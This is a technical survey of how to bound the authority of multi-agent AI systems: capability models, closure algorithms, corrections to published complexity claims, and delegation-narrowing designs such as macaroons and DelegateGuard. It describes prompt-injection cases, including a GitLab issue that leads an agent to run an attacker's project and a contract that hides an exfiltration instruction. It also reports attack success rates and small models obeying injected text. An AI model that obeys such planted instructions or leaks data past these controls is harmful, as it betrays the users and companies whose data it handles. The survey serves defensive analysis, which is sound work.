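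These tests assume that every subject cooperates fully. Bishop and Snyder concede that this may be prudent but is not very realistic. They suggest counting how many subjects must cooperate, which Snyder (1980) studies in more detail in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. If the conspirators are independent people, a route that needs many of them is less likely to succeed. The count means less for agents, because a single orchestrator can direct all of them.

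### Why take-grant is too coarse

The forwarder Alice gave Bob, which lets her cut off his access to Carol later, follows a pattern called the Caretaker. It passes Carol's replies to Bob but should never give him direct access to Carol, because Alice could not revoke that access.

*A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, by Spiessens and Van Roy, found that take-grant cannot represent this simple program directly. If Bob has the take right over the Caretaker, he can take its token for Carol. If he has the grant right, he can give the Caretaker access to himself, and the Caretaker can then grant him access to Carol. If he has neither, the Caretaker can forward data for him but not tokens. An analyst could avoid the problem by splitting the program into several parts, but the model would no longer resemble the code.

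Take-grant models only two kinds of behaviour. An active subject might use any right it holds in any way the rules allow, while a passive object uses none. The model also treats a take right as a permanent power to collect every right another subject holds. In a real program, though, the code that receives a request determines what the caller gets back. The Caretaker's code, for example, returns Carol's replies but never its own token for Carol.

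Spiessens and Van Roy first tried describing each subject by eight yes-or-no properties. These record whether it might give out or accept tokens or data, both when it calls others and when others call it. The eight properties allow 2⁸ = 256 kinds of behaviour, but they could not represent the Caretaker, which has to treat its token for Carol differently from tokens it receives to forward. Spiessens and Van Roy concluded that a subject's behaviour has to depend on what it knows about other subjects.

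### A safe upper bound

Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy, in *SCOLL*, introduce a language for writing such descriptions. The name stands for Safe Collaboration Language. A SCOLL program contains rules for how each subject might behave, rules for what happens when two subjects interact, and a list of who has access to whom at the start. Spiessens, Jaradin and Van Roy, in *SCOLL and SCOLLAR*, give several rules for interaction. One of them, in simplified form, is:

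mayGive(A, X, B) ∧ mayAccept(B) ∧ has(A, X) ∧ has(A, B) ⇒ has(B, X)

Under this rule, B gets access to X if A has access to B, A has access to X, A might call B and give it X, and B might accept what callers give it. If any of these four conditions is missing, the rule adds no access. The Caretaker's own rules let it accept tokens from callers, forward them to Carol, and return whatever Carol gives it, but none lets it give out the token for Carol that it held at the start.

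The SCOLL software computes the closure of the starting facts under these rules. Because rules can add facts but never remove them, the calculation must end if there are finitely many subjects and kinds of fact. Revocation needs a workaround that uses one subject to represent the Caretaker before Alice switches it off and another to represent it afterwards.

The software can also work out how a trusted program has to behave. Jaradin and colleagues required that Bob never get direct access to Carol but be able to get access to another subject, Dave, through her. They searched for the least restrictive limits on Carol. She must not return herself to a caller or give herself to Bob or Dave. She also must not both give herself to Alice and give Alice to Bob or Dave. Either action is safe alone, but together they let Bob call Alice and get Carol from her, because Alice passes on whatever she receives.

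To keep the number of subjects finite, SCOLL can treat several programs as one, which might do anything that any of them might do. Let g(x) be the group that contains program x. Jaradin and colleagues prove that

if g(x) cannot get access to g(y), then x cannot get access to y

The grouped model therefore gives a safe upper bound. It may include access that no real program could get, but it never omits access that the detailed model allows. If the bound is too loose, the analyst can split a group and run the calculation again.

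The guarantee covers access to subjects but not every flow of data. Spiessens and colleagues warn that two untrusted programs can communicate through a trusted one if the first can influence its behaviour and the second can observe the result. Agents constantly exchange text, so an analyst using SCOLL for Ana's company would have to add rules for how customer data moves. The earlier model with eight properties already tracks data separately.

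### Agents that create agents

Grouping also lets us analyse agents that do not exist yet. Spiessens and Van Roy prove that creating new subjects adds nothing to what the original ones can reach, provided that the parent has access to itself and the child can behave only in ways that its parent might. Any route through the child could then go through the parent instead.

Codex's child agents come close to this case because each is a copy of the main assistant. For other systems, the analyst can give the parent access to itself and add to the parent's description everything its descendants might do. If Planner could start an agent that uses a file editor, the analyst would treat Planner as able to use the editor too.

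The theorem assumes that a child starts with only what its parent gives it. Some agent systems break this assumption, because a child's role can give it permissions that its parent lacks. The analyst would have to add the permissions of every available role to the parent's starting set before grouping them. If users or administrators can define new roles while the system is running, the analyst also needs a limit on what those roles can include.

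Treating a group of agents as one subject can cause false alarms. Suppose an orchestrator can start one child that reads customer records and another that sends outside mail, and ordinary code prevents either child from sending anything to the other or back to the orchestrator. The three agents appear able to send the records out if they are treated as one subject. Modelling the children separately would remove the false alarm, but the analyst would have to include the code that keeps them apart.

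### When to rely on a model's behaviour

An upper bound is safe only if each description covers everything the agent might do. The analyst therefore needs to know what the agent will not do, and testing a language model does not establish this. Leak rates in Ma and colleagues' simulated workflows varied widely between models, and even a model that leaked nothing in a thousand tests might still leak something when given a new request or hostile text.

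To give a security guarantee, an analyst should therefore assume that a language model will pass on anything it can to anyone it can reach, even if its prompt tells it to keep customer data confidential. Spiessens and Van Roy make the same assumption about programs whose behaviour is unknown.

The analyst can rely on limits that ordinary code enforces around the model. If Mail's software accepts only a date and a recipient from an approved list, the model cannot attach a customer record. If the software keeps tokens where the model cannot read them and provides no way to transfer them, the analyst can treat the agent as passing on text but not tokens. But if a token appears as text in the model's conversation, the model can copy it into any message.

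Spiessens and Van Roy advise assuming that any program others can call may pass data between its callers, unless its programmer has taken precautions against this. Even a reviewing agent that only answers yes or no could reveal a customer's details, one answer at a time, if a caller can keep asking.

A model's expected behaviour still helps decide which problems to fix first. If two routes lead to the same harm, and agents in tests often follow one and rarely the other, it makes sense to close the common one first. The rare route should stay in the upper bound on reachable authority, because an attacker may find a way to make agents follow it more often.

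The worst-case assumption can produce many false alarms. Any agent that can read something confidential and write free text to an outsider counts as a leak, even if it would never disclose anything. Administrators who get too many of these warnings may start to ignore them, or cut connections that employees need. Jaradin and colleagues demonstrate SCOLL only on the Caretaker, so their results do not show how often its warnings would be false in a large system of agents.

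## How is reachable authority computed for a given set of agents?

Given a fixed list of agents and rules, a program can quickly compute an upper bound on what the agents can reach. Like SCOLL, it does this by computing a closure. The hard part is making sure the rules cover everything the agents could do.

### The procedure

The analyst works through four steps:

1. List the agents, the permissions each one holds and the calls each one can make. Include agents that others could create, and any shared storage that lets one agent pass data to another.
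2. Choose whose permissions apply when one agent calls another.
3. Write a rule for each way in which some facts together yield another.
4. Compute the closure of the starting facts and check it for forbidden outcomes.

Suppose Ana's company lets each agent use its own permissions, and an analyst wants to know what Planner can reach. The analyst can describe the leak with seven facts, leaving out the calendar because it isn't involved.

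| Symbol | Fact | True at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | Planner can call Records | Yes |
| c₂ | Planner can call Mail | Yes |
| p₁ | Records may read customer records | Yes |
| p₂ | Mail may send mail outside the company | Yes |
| d | Planner can get customer data | To be computed |
| s | Planner can send text outside the company | To be computed |
| f | Customer data can leave the company | To be computed |

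Three rules connect them:

- Rule 1: {c₁, p₁} → d
- Rule 2: {c₂, p₂} → s
- Rule 3: {d, s} → f

Rule 3 assumes that Planner can copy text from a reply into a message.

Adding up the agents' permissions would miss the leak. Between them, the three agents may read Ana's calendar, read customer records and send mail outside the company. Customer data leaving the company is an outcome, not a permission, so a program that compared this list with the company's forbidden outcomes would find no match unless it also applied rule 3, which connects the permissions to the leak.

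The choice in step 2 changes the inputs to the rules. Under the agent–user overlap, Ana must also hold each permission, so the analyst would add a₁, Ana's permission to read customer records, to rule 1, and a₂, Ana's permission to send outside mail, to rule 2. Ana has a₁ but not a₂, so the closure would contain d but neither s nor f.

### The counter algorithm

The obvious way to compute a closure is to go through all the rules repeatedly until a full pass adds nothing. This wastes time rechecking rules whose inputs have not changed. Spera uses a faster method, which is standard in logic programming. The program keeps a counter for each rule, showing how many of its inputs are still missing, and an index of the rules that use each fact. It then proceeds as follows:

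1. Set each counter to the number of inputs in its rule, and put the starting facts on a to-do list.
2. Take a fact off the list and subtract one from the counter of every rule that uses it.
3. If a counter reaches zero, add that rule's output to the list, unless the program has already found it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

For Ana's company, the counters change like this:

| Fact taken off the list | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | New fact |
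|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| c₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| c₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | None |
| p₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | d |
| p₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | s |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | f |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Let n be the number of facts, m the number of rules and k the largest number of inputs in any rule. Each fact comes off the list at most once, and each rule's counter falls at most k times. The total time is therefore at most a constant multiple of n + mk, written O(n + mk). Here n = 7, m = 3 and k = 2, and the program takes seven facts off the list and makes six subtractions, for a total of 13 steps. The formula assumes that each rule has one output, but an analyst can always split a rule with several outputs into rules with one output each.

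For a larger system, the analyst would write templates such as "if agent x can call agent y, and y can get data z, then x can get z", and a program would generate a rule for each combination of x, y and z. With 100 agents that can all call one another and 50 kinds of data, this template produces 100 × 99 × 50 = 495,000 rules, which an ordinary computer can process in seconds.

A counter that stops at one is also useful, because it means one more fact would complete the rule. Under the agent–user overlap, rule 2's counter stops at one because only a₂ is missing. The company can therefore see that letting Ana send outside mail would also let customer data out.

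### A shortcut for chain overlap

Under chain overlap, what an agent may use depends on everyone in the chain that led to it, and a large system can contain far too many chains to check one by one. Fortunately, there is no need to. As before, P(x) stands for x's permissions. For a chain x₀ → x₁ → … → xⱼ and a permission p,

p ∈ P(x₀) ∩ P(x₁) ∩ … ∩ P(xⱼ) exactly when p ∈ P(xᵢ) for every i

An agent at the end of a chain can use a permission only if every user and agent on the chain holds it. The analyst can therefore take one permission at a time, remove every user and agent that lacks it from the map of calls, and search what remains, starting from the user. Any agent the search reaches can use the permission. With q permissions, v users and agents, and e possible calls, this takes O(q(v + e)) time, regardless of the number of chains.

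| Permission | Who holds it | Who can use it when Ana makes a request |
|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's calendar | Ana, Planner | Ana, Planner |
| Read customer records | Ana, Records | Ana |
| Send mail outside the company | Mail | Nobody |

Records may read customer records, but Ana can get to it only through Planner, which lacks that permission.

Separate searches can mislead if an operation needs two permissions at once. An agent might be able to use the first permission when one agent calls it and the second when another does, but never both in the same call. For such an operation, the analyst should search only among agents that hold both permissions. If agents can use the permissions in separate calls and carry results from one call to the next, the analyst can add what the searches found to the starting facts and compute a closure as before.

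*Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, attaches limits to each delegation instead of to each agent. An agent's authority on a path cannot exceed the intersection of the limits along that path. The same shortcut works if the analyst searches only the delegations that allow the operation in question. The model can also restrict an agent further based on its current security state, so the search still gives an upper bound.

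Java's stack inspection also checked one permission at a time, looking back through the chain of calls. Banerjee and Naumann (2013), in *A Simple Semantics and Static Analysis for Stack Inspection*, prove that the system gets the same answer without looking back if each call passes along the set of permissions still in force.

Their work also shows how to handle exceptions like Java's doPrivileged. In their example, an ordinary user may change a password but may not write to the password file. The password program checks that the user may make the change, then turns on its own permission to write. A search for write permission would miss this if it started only from the user. It must also start from every program the user can reach, by any route, that may use the permission on its own authority.

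### Finding what to remove

A company whose agents can reach a forbidden outcome can use minimal unsafe sets to decide what to change. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. The minimal coalitions in *AuthorityLens* apply the same idea to principals. The leak in Ana's company needs all four starting facts, so {c₁, c₂, p₁, p₂} is the only minimal unsafe set among them. The company can stop the leak by withdrawing either permission or blocking either call.

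Suppose the company adds an agent called Newsletter, which may also send outside mail, and lets Planner call it. There are now two minimal unsafe sets, one with Mail and one with Newsletter. Withdrawing Mail's permission would no longer stop the leak, but stopping Planner from calling Records would.

Spera suggests listing all the minimal unsafe sets in advance. A program would then check a new group of agents by testing whether their combined capabilities include any set on the list. This is correct but may be slower than computing the closure directly, because the list can be very long. The list is more useful for planning repairs.

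A derivation record lists, in order, the rules by which the agents can reach an outcome. For the leak, these are rules 1, 2 and 3. The program can build the record by storing each new fact with the rule that produced it. Anyone can then check the record by applying the rules in the same order, without trusting the program that found it. A record of ℓ rules takes O(ℓk) time to check.

A record shows only one way to reach an outcome, and it may include more than the outcome requires. If one rule yields f from a alone and another yields f from a and b together, a record based on the second rule would include b, even though removing b would not prevent f. After any repair, the company should compute the closure again.

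### Updating the result after a change

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translates the rules into Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from a database. Rule 3 becomes

has(d) ∧ has(s) ⇒ has(f)

and a further rule, has(f) ⇒ forbidden, marks the outcome as one the company wants to prevent. The translation preserves the closure, so analysts can use existing database methods to update it.

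Adding a permission is simple because the closure can only grow. The program keeps its counters, puts the new fact on the to-do list and continues. A new rule starts with a count of the inputs it still lacks and has no effect until all of them are available.

Removing something is harder, because a fact may have more than one derivation. A method called delete and rederive handles this in two stages. Suppose the company has both Mail and Newsletter, and withdraws Mail's permission. The program first deletes everything it had derived using that permission, which includes s and f. It then looks for other ways to derive the deleted facts. Newsletter can still send outside mail, so the program restores s and, with it, f.

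Deleting first prevents facts from being kept only because they support each other. Suppose two agents share notes, so each can get whatever the other can, and the only one with permission to read customer records loses it. A program that checked only whether each fact still had some support would wrongly keep both agents' access, each justified by the other's. Delete and rederive removes both agents' access and restores neither, because no other source supports it.

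The program needs the original rules to update its results after a permission is removed, because the computed results alone do not contain enough information. *ResidualAuth* (2026) proves a version of this point for delegation. Suppose Ana can call Planner and Planner can call Records. Letting Ana call Records directly adds nothing to the list of agents she can reach. But if the company later stops Planner from calling Records, Ana keeps her access to Records only if she has the direct route. A system that had stored only the list could not determine whether she has it.

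Withdrawing a permission also does not erase what an agent has already read. If Planner still has a customer's details in its conversation, the analyst must include them as a starting fact.

Spera gives the time for an update as O(|Δ|(n + mk)), where |Δ| is the number of facts the change affects, and the time to recompute from scratch as O(n(n + mk)). But the second figure is for a larger calculation, the "safe audit surface", which also ranks the capabilities that the agents lack by how much each would add, and needs a separate closure for each one. Computing the closure alone from scratch takes only O(n + mk), so his bound shows no advantage to updating it. His proof that the gap can grow without limit also fails, because every capability in its example is already reachable and there is nothing left to rank. Updating may still be faster in practice when a change affects few rules, but for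 most companies it would be simpler to recompute the closure each time.

### Errors in the theory

Spera makes several further claims about these calculations, and some are false. One is that adding capabilities has diminishing returns (submodularity), which would mean that a capability never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets.

His own three-element example of safe agents forming an unsafe group refutes this. Its only rule is {u₁, u₂} → f. If the agents start with nothing, the number of elements they gain is:

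| Added to the empty set | Closure | Elements gained |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | {u₁} | 1 |
| u₂ | {u₂} | 1 |
| u₁ and u₂ | {u₁, u₂, f} | 3 |

Adding u₂ to nothing gains one element, but adding it to u₁ gains two, because it also unlocks f. The returns increase.

The error matters because Spera relies on submodularity to claim that a greedy method, which repeatedly picks whichever capability adds the most, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Suppose an auditor uses this method to find the two permissions that would add most to an agent's reach. Permissions A and B unlock nothing separately but 100 outcomes together, while C and D each unlock one outcome. The greedy method picks C and D, for a gain of 4 counting the permissions themselves, and misses the dangerous combination of A and B, which would gain 102. The guarantee does hold when every rule has only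 one input, because no outcome then depends on a combination of capabilities.

Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. That would put it among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof. No fast algorithm is known for any coNP-complete problem. But the closure provides a fast test for this one:

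1. Compute the closure of the set and confirm that it contains a forbidden outcome.
2. Remove one member, compute the closure of the rest and confirm that it contains no forbidden outcome.
3. Put the member back and repeat step 2 for each of the others.

For a set B, this test takes |B| + 1 closures, or O((|B| + 1)(n + mk)) time, so the four facts behind Ana's leak require five closures. The test doesn't need to remove several members at once, because removing more can only shrink the closure. If the problem were coNP-complete, this test would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Spera's proof is mistaken because it starts from a problem that he describes as coNP-complete but that has an equally easy test.

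Finding minimal unsafe sets can be much harder than checking one. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs 20 ingredients, and each ingredient has its own two permissions, either of which can supply it. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal unsafe sets of permissions, so even listing them takes a long time. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, because it includes the problem of choosing the fewest items with at least one from every set in a collection, which nobody knows how to solve quickly.

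A third claim, from Spera, is that every safe addition to a set of capabilities is a near miss, meaning a fact that would complete a rule by itself. But in the three-element example, an agent with nothing can safely gain u₁, and u₁ is not a near miss because the rule would still lack u₂. A company that reviewed only near misses would therefore overlook the early approvals in a dangerous sequence.

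Spera does not appear to have corrected any of these claims. His Datalog paper repeats the coNP-completeness claim, and *Safety as Computation* (2026), which uses the same framework, repeats the submodularity claim. The errors do not affect the counter algorithm or the result that safe agents can form an unsafe group.

### The tools in one coding session

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool available to it in one session. It listed 143, of which 43 were visible at the start, and it could load the other 100 by searching for them. The agent also sorted the tools' effects into ten broad classes, such as writing files, using the network, publishing something, contacting a person and starting another agent.

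The 43 starting tools already reached all ten classes of effect, so the 100 hidden tools added no new ones, as Takashita had expected them to. The shell alone could produce five of the ten, since it could write files, start processes, use the network, change the code repository and read secrets stored in the environment. Removing every other tool that had one of these effects would therefore not have prevented that effect. The shell lacked the credentials needed to produce the other five.

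Among the 43 starting tools, four classes depended on the shell alone. If only the shell had been removed, the agent could have regained three of them by loading other tools and would have lost just one, reading secrets. A company that removes the shell therefore also needs to control which tools the agent can load.

The inventory covers one session of one product. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, without testing them, and the count does not reflect any permission prompts. The inventory lists each effect separately, so it provides starting facts for a closure but does not show which harmful outcomes the effects could produce together.

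### When the rules are wrong

An analyst who wants a security guarantee should include doubtful rules, because a missing rule can only make the closure too small. If a doubtful rule describes something that cannot happen, including it can only make the closure too large, which leads to more false alarms.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how common false alarms can be. The study examined skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. A program used text patterns to label each skill with capabilities such as reading files or using the network. It then flagged any pair whose combined labels matched one of ten dangerous combinations. Of 211,575 pairs in which each skill passed on its own, the program flagged 22.25%. After reviewing a sample of 200 matches, the researchers estimated that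 only 18.2% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

A real risk may never materialise. In tests, the installed skills determined which actions were possible, but whether they happened depended largely on the model. When users directly asked the models to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted at least the download in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when no skills were installed.

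Stricter rules for linking skills produce fewer false alarms. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes KnotScryer, a program that links one skill's output to another's input only if the data types are compatible, the agent can see the output and control the input, and the skills' own files provide evidence for the link. Among 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security review, KnotScryer found 612 dangerous combinations. With the model GLM-5.1, 85.6% of the combinations KnotScryer identified worked as attacks, compared with 16.5% to 18.2% for simpler methods. In one case, text in a public GitLab issue led an agent to use a separate deployment skill to install and run an attacker's project.

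But KnotScryer can miss real routes because it drops links that lack enough evidence and limits the number of links from each output to keep the graph manageable. It is a good way to decide what to fix first, but finding no routes does not prove that a set of skills is safe.

Checking pairs will also miss outcomes that need three inputs. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) looked for failures that appeared only when three updates to an agent's surrounding software were combined, and found 3 among 578 eligible combinations on one benchmark. Such failures may be rare. The counter algorithm handles them easily, but only if someone has written the three-input rule.

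Reading the code can reveal routes that nobody thought to list. Takashita built a checker that works out which functions in a program can call which others. In a trading application, it caught all eight faults that Takashita had planted, while a search for forbidden function names caught two. But in a second application, it initially found only three of the 11 functions that could reach something dangerous, because it overlooked one way of sending messages and one way of naming modules, neither of which the first application used. The checker catches some omissions automatically by stopping with an error if the code uses a destination missing from the analyst's list. Reading the code cannot reveal a route that exists only because a language model might copy text from one place to another.

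Rules of this kind also cannot add up payments to check the total against a cap, and a new fact cannot cancel an old one. To represent a reliable filter on outgoing mail, the analyst therefore has to remove or change the rule that lets customer data out.

### New tools and inaccurate descriptions

Many agents can find new tools while they work, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each new tool adds facts and rules. The safest approach is to keep a tool unavailable until a program has added its rules and checked that the new closure contains no forbidden outcome. If the company cannot do this, the analyst should assume from the start that the agent has every tool it could load. Takashita points out that observing which tools an agent uses for a while is not enough, because the agent can load others later.

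The rules for a new tool usually come from its description, which may be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model compared 19,200 tool descriptions with their code and found inconsistencies in 9.93%. One example is a weather tool that also records which cities the user asks about and reports each query to an analytics service. Such mismatches can be accidental, for example when a developer changes the code but forgets to update the description.

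The most common of these inconsistencies was a description that overstated what the code could do, which might cause a false alarm but would not hide a dangerous route. Undeclared functions and side effects are more serious because they can hide one. If the lookup tool that Records uses also sent each customer's name to an outside analytics service, customer data would leave the company without Mail's help, and the analyst's three rules would not show it.

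This problem also affects systems that enforce limits while agents run. *ChainCaps* (2026) restricts what agents can do with data as it passes between tools, but its guarantee holds only if the tools' declarations are accurate and the relevant calls go through its checkpoint. Analysts can depend less on descriptions by basing the rules on limits outside the tool, such as the credentials it holds and the network addresses it can contact. If the lookup tool has no external network access, it cannot upload customers' names, whatever its description leaves out.

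## Can delegation be built so that authority never grows along a chain?

A closure shows what a set of agents can reach once someone has configured them. A designer can also limit delegation itself by letting each agent pass on no more authority than it received. Under this rule, called attenuation, delegated authority cannot grow along a chain, and the proof is short. Customer data can still leave Ana's company, though, because the rule does not cover permissions that agents already hold or harm that the user's own authority allows.

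### The rule and its proof

Treat a grant as a set of operations, such as reading one customer's record. A user gives the first agent the root grant G₀, that agent gives the next one G₁, and so on. The rule is

Gᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Gᵢ for every i

and the claim is that Gₙ ⊆ G₀ for every n, so no agent on the chain receives more than its root granted. The proof is by induction:

1. The claim holds for n = 0, because G₀ ⊆ G₀.
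2. Suppose it holds for some n, so that Gₙ ⊆ G₀. The rule gives Gₙ₊₁ ⊆ Gₙ. Every operation in Gₙ₊₁ is therefore in Gₙ, and so in G₀, which means the claim also holds for n + 1.

If an agent delegates to several others, the proof applies separately to the chain leading to each one. It also works for grants that contain more than a set of operations, provided that no budget or time limit increases from one step to the next and no prohibition is removed.

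The proof assumes that something the agents cannot influence checks every delegation, and that no agent can forge a grant. For grants to limit what agents really do, three more things must be true:

- Every action passes through a check against the agent's grant.
- The agents have no permissions besides their grants.
- A grant keeps its meaning. If it covers a folder and someone later moves payroll files there, authority grows without any delegation.

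### How macaroons prevent a holder from removing restrictions

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to enforce the rule without a central service approving each delegation. A macaroon is a token, similar to a web cookie, to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. It relies on HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody without the key can produce the right code, and the code does not reveal the key.

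Suppose the customer database has a secret key K. It gives Planner a macaroon with an identifier, id, and the code

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Planner wants Records to see only customer 17. It writes that restriction as a caveat, c₁, and computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

It then gives Records id, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. Records can add a second caveat c₂, "before noon", by computing s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂), and then pass the result to a helper. When the helper makes a request, the database starts from K and recomputes the codes in order. It accepts the request only if the last code matches and the request meets every caveat.

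The helper cannot remove "before noon" without s₁, which it never received and cannot work out from s₂. Adding a looser caveat does not help either, because the request must meet every caveat. For example, if a macaroon has several expiry times, the earliest one applies (Madden, 2024).

Only a service that has K can check this kind of macaroon, so an outside organisation must either share the key or ask the issuer to check it. Madden also lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

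A more basic limitation is that holders do not have to add any restrictions. An orchestrator can give every sub-agent an exact copy of its own macaroon without breaking the rule. Some part of the system has to choose the restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system, CAPMAS, that matches permissions to the meaning of the task before narrowing a macaroon. A bad match could give a sub-agent more authority than it needs, but never more than its parent has.

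### Scopes and budgets that can only shrink

*Bounded Agents* takes this choice away from the agents. A gateway between the agents and their tools keeps a scope for each agent, S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the combinations of actions that it must not carry out in one session. At each delegation, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope that an administrator set for the child's role:

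S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each delegation can only remove permissions and add prohibitions. The first three parts amount to chain overlap, so Ana's lookup works only if Planner's scope also includes customer records.

Six ceilings also apply, and no child's ceiling can be higher than its parent's. They limit the number of delegation steps, the total potential damage (the "blast radius"), irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across domains, and computing cost.

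The company scores each resource from 0 to 1 for potential damage. By default, the number of people or systems affected counts for 40% of the score, irreversibility for 40% and sensitivity for 20%. In the paper's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a customer record 0.72. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's score fits within the agent's ceiling minus the amount the chain has already used up.

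The suggested default cuts the ceiling to 70% at each step. If Ana's task starts with a ceiling of 2, Planner gets 1.4 and Records gets 0.98. After reading one customer record, Records has 0.26 left, which is enough for a calendar entry but not for a second customer record. If the task starts with a ceiling of 1, Records gets 0.49 and cannot read any customer record. A company therefore has to choose these numbers carefully so that its agents can do useful work.

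*Bounded Agents* proves that the resources within an agent's reach never increase from one step to the next. For this to hold, a child agent's recorded spending must start at least as high as its parent's. Otherwise, an agent could get a fresh budget by creating a child.

Before allowing an action, the gateway also verifies the agent's identity, ties the request to the current task, and compares the action with the purpose the user declared at the start. A high-impact action needs a single-use approval for that exact action. The gateway does not act if it cannot write to the log.

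The direct test of delegation used 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. All 99 gave the expected result, which shows that the program follows its specification in those cases. The larger tests used InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two public benchmarks in which hostile text is used to misdirect a single agent with tools. These tests provide evidence about the gateway's other checks but little about whether authority narrows along a chain.

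On InjecAgent, a program checked whether the gateway would block each attacker's tool call. Without the gateway, every call counted as a success. With the gateway, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm still did. Many of these needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope.

In the AgentDojo tests, the attacker's call was inserted after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker controlled the model. The gateway reduced the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment.

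Across 949 pairings of user tasks and attacks, the protection lowered the share of user tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when nobody did. In a separate comparison, a rule-based system called Progent also stopped every attack and completed about as many user tasks. Progent's rules apply to individual tools, so these benchmarks do not show an advantage from tracking delegation.

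### Limits on purpose, data and destination

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses grants to specify what each agent may do with data and where it may send it. Each grant names its holder and a purpose, and lists the permitted data labels, operations and destinations. It also records how many more times the holder's authority may pass to another agent and whether someone has revoked the grant.

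A child's purpose must fall within its parent's. The child's labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the parent's, and its remaining depth must be smaller. The monitor that enforces these conditions also checks every message, tool call and write to shared memory, and rejects any action if an earlier grant in the chain is no longer active.

In the paper's example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator is allowed to send results to the user or to an internal destination. It gives a formatting agent the narrower purpose "contract.summarize/format", permission to transform and send the text, and the user as its only destination. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send its restrictive clauses to an outside address. If the formatting agent tries to obey, the monitor blocks the message because that address is not in the agent's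 grant.

The researchers built 45 attacks from five office workflows. Some tried to send data outside, some to create a child with more authority, and some to act after the user had cancelled the task. The monitor blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. This again tested whether the program followed its specification, but the blocking mattered because two small language models often attempted what the attacker wanted: Qwen2.5-7B in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44.

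A further experiment ran complete workflows with scripted agents and compared five treatments:

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules based on data labels | 20% | 100% |
| Monitor that looks for secrets in outgoing text | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

DelegateGuard did not leak less than a fixed list of permitted destinations. But in ten other tests, it blocked every attempt, while the fixed list allowed them all. Five of these tests involved a cancelled task, and in the other five an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

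The protection depends on what the root grant allows. When the researchers added one outside address to it "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Labels are another weak point. The software that supplies the data is supposed to attach them, but in some tests the monitor accepted whatever labels an agent declared, so a dishonest agent could leave one out.

### Three variations

*AGENTCAP* applies a stricter rule to the tokens it issues. A child's token must cover exactly the same action and resource as its parent's, with no larger budget, no longer lifetime, and less remaining depth. A supervisor can therefore give a worker fewer calls and less time, but cannot use this mechanism to narrow access from all customer records to one.

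The system mainly adds a check on where sensitive details came from. It allows a payment if the recipient appears in the user's instructions, but not if the recipient appears only in an email the agent has read. This can stop some harmful actions that are within an agent's scope.

The evaluation compared agents with and without the system, using one run for each condition:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
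|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Progent, this time with model-generated rules, stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks (68% versus 78%). In much smaller tests of delegation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

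*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) adds checks before, during and after each action. A central service signs each delegation after checking that authority has not grown. A language model compares the subtask with the original request, a proxy allows only listed operations, and a final check allows only listed types of output. An automated search through about 2.7 million states of a simplified model found no violation of the six properties that don't depend on interpreting language. This result supports the design but does not verify the working program.

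In Patil's benchmark of 516 scenarios, the full system stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 legitimate actions. An undefended system stopped none of the attacks. Patil built both the benchmark and the defence, and designed each attack so that one of the checks could catch it. The checks on operations and outputs stopped all 150 attacks without the language model. Before further training, the language-model check alone stopped only 13.3%.

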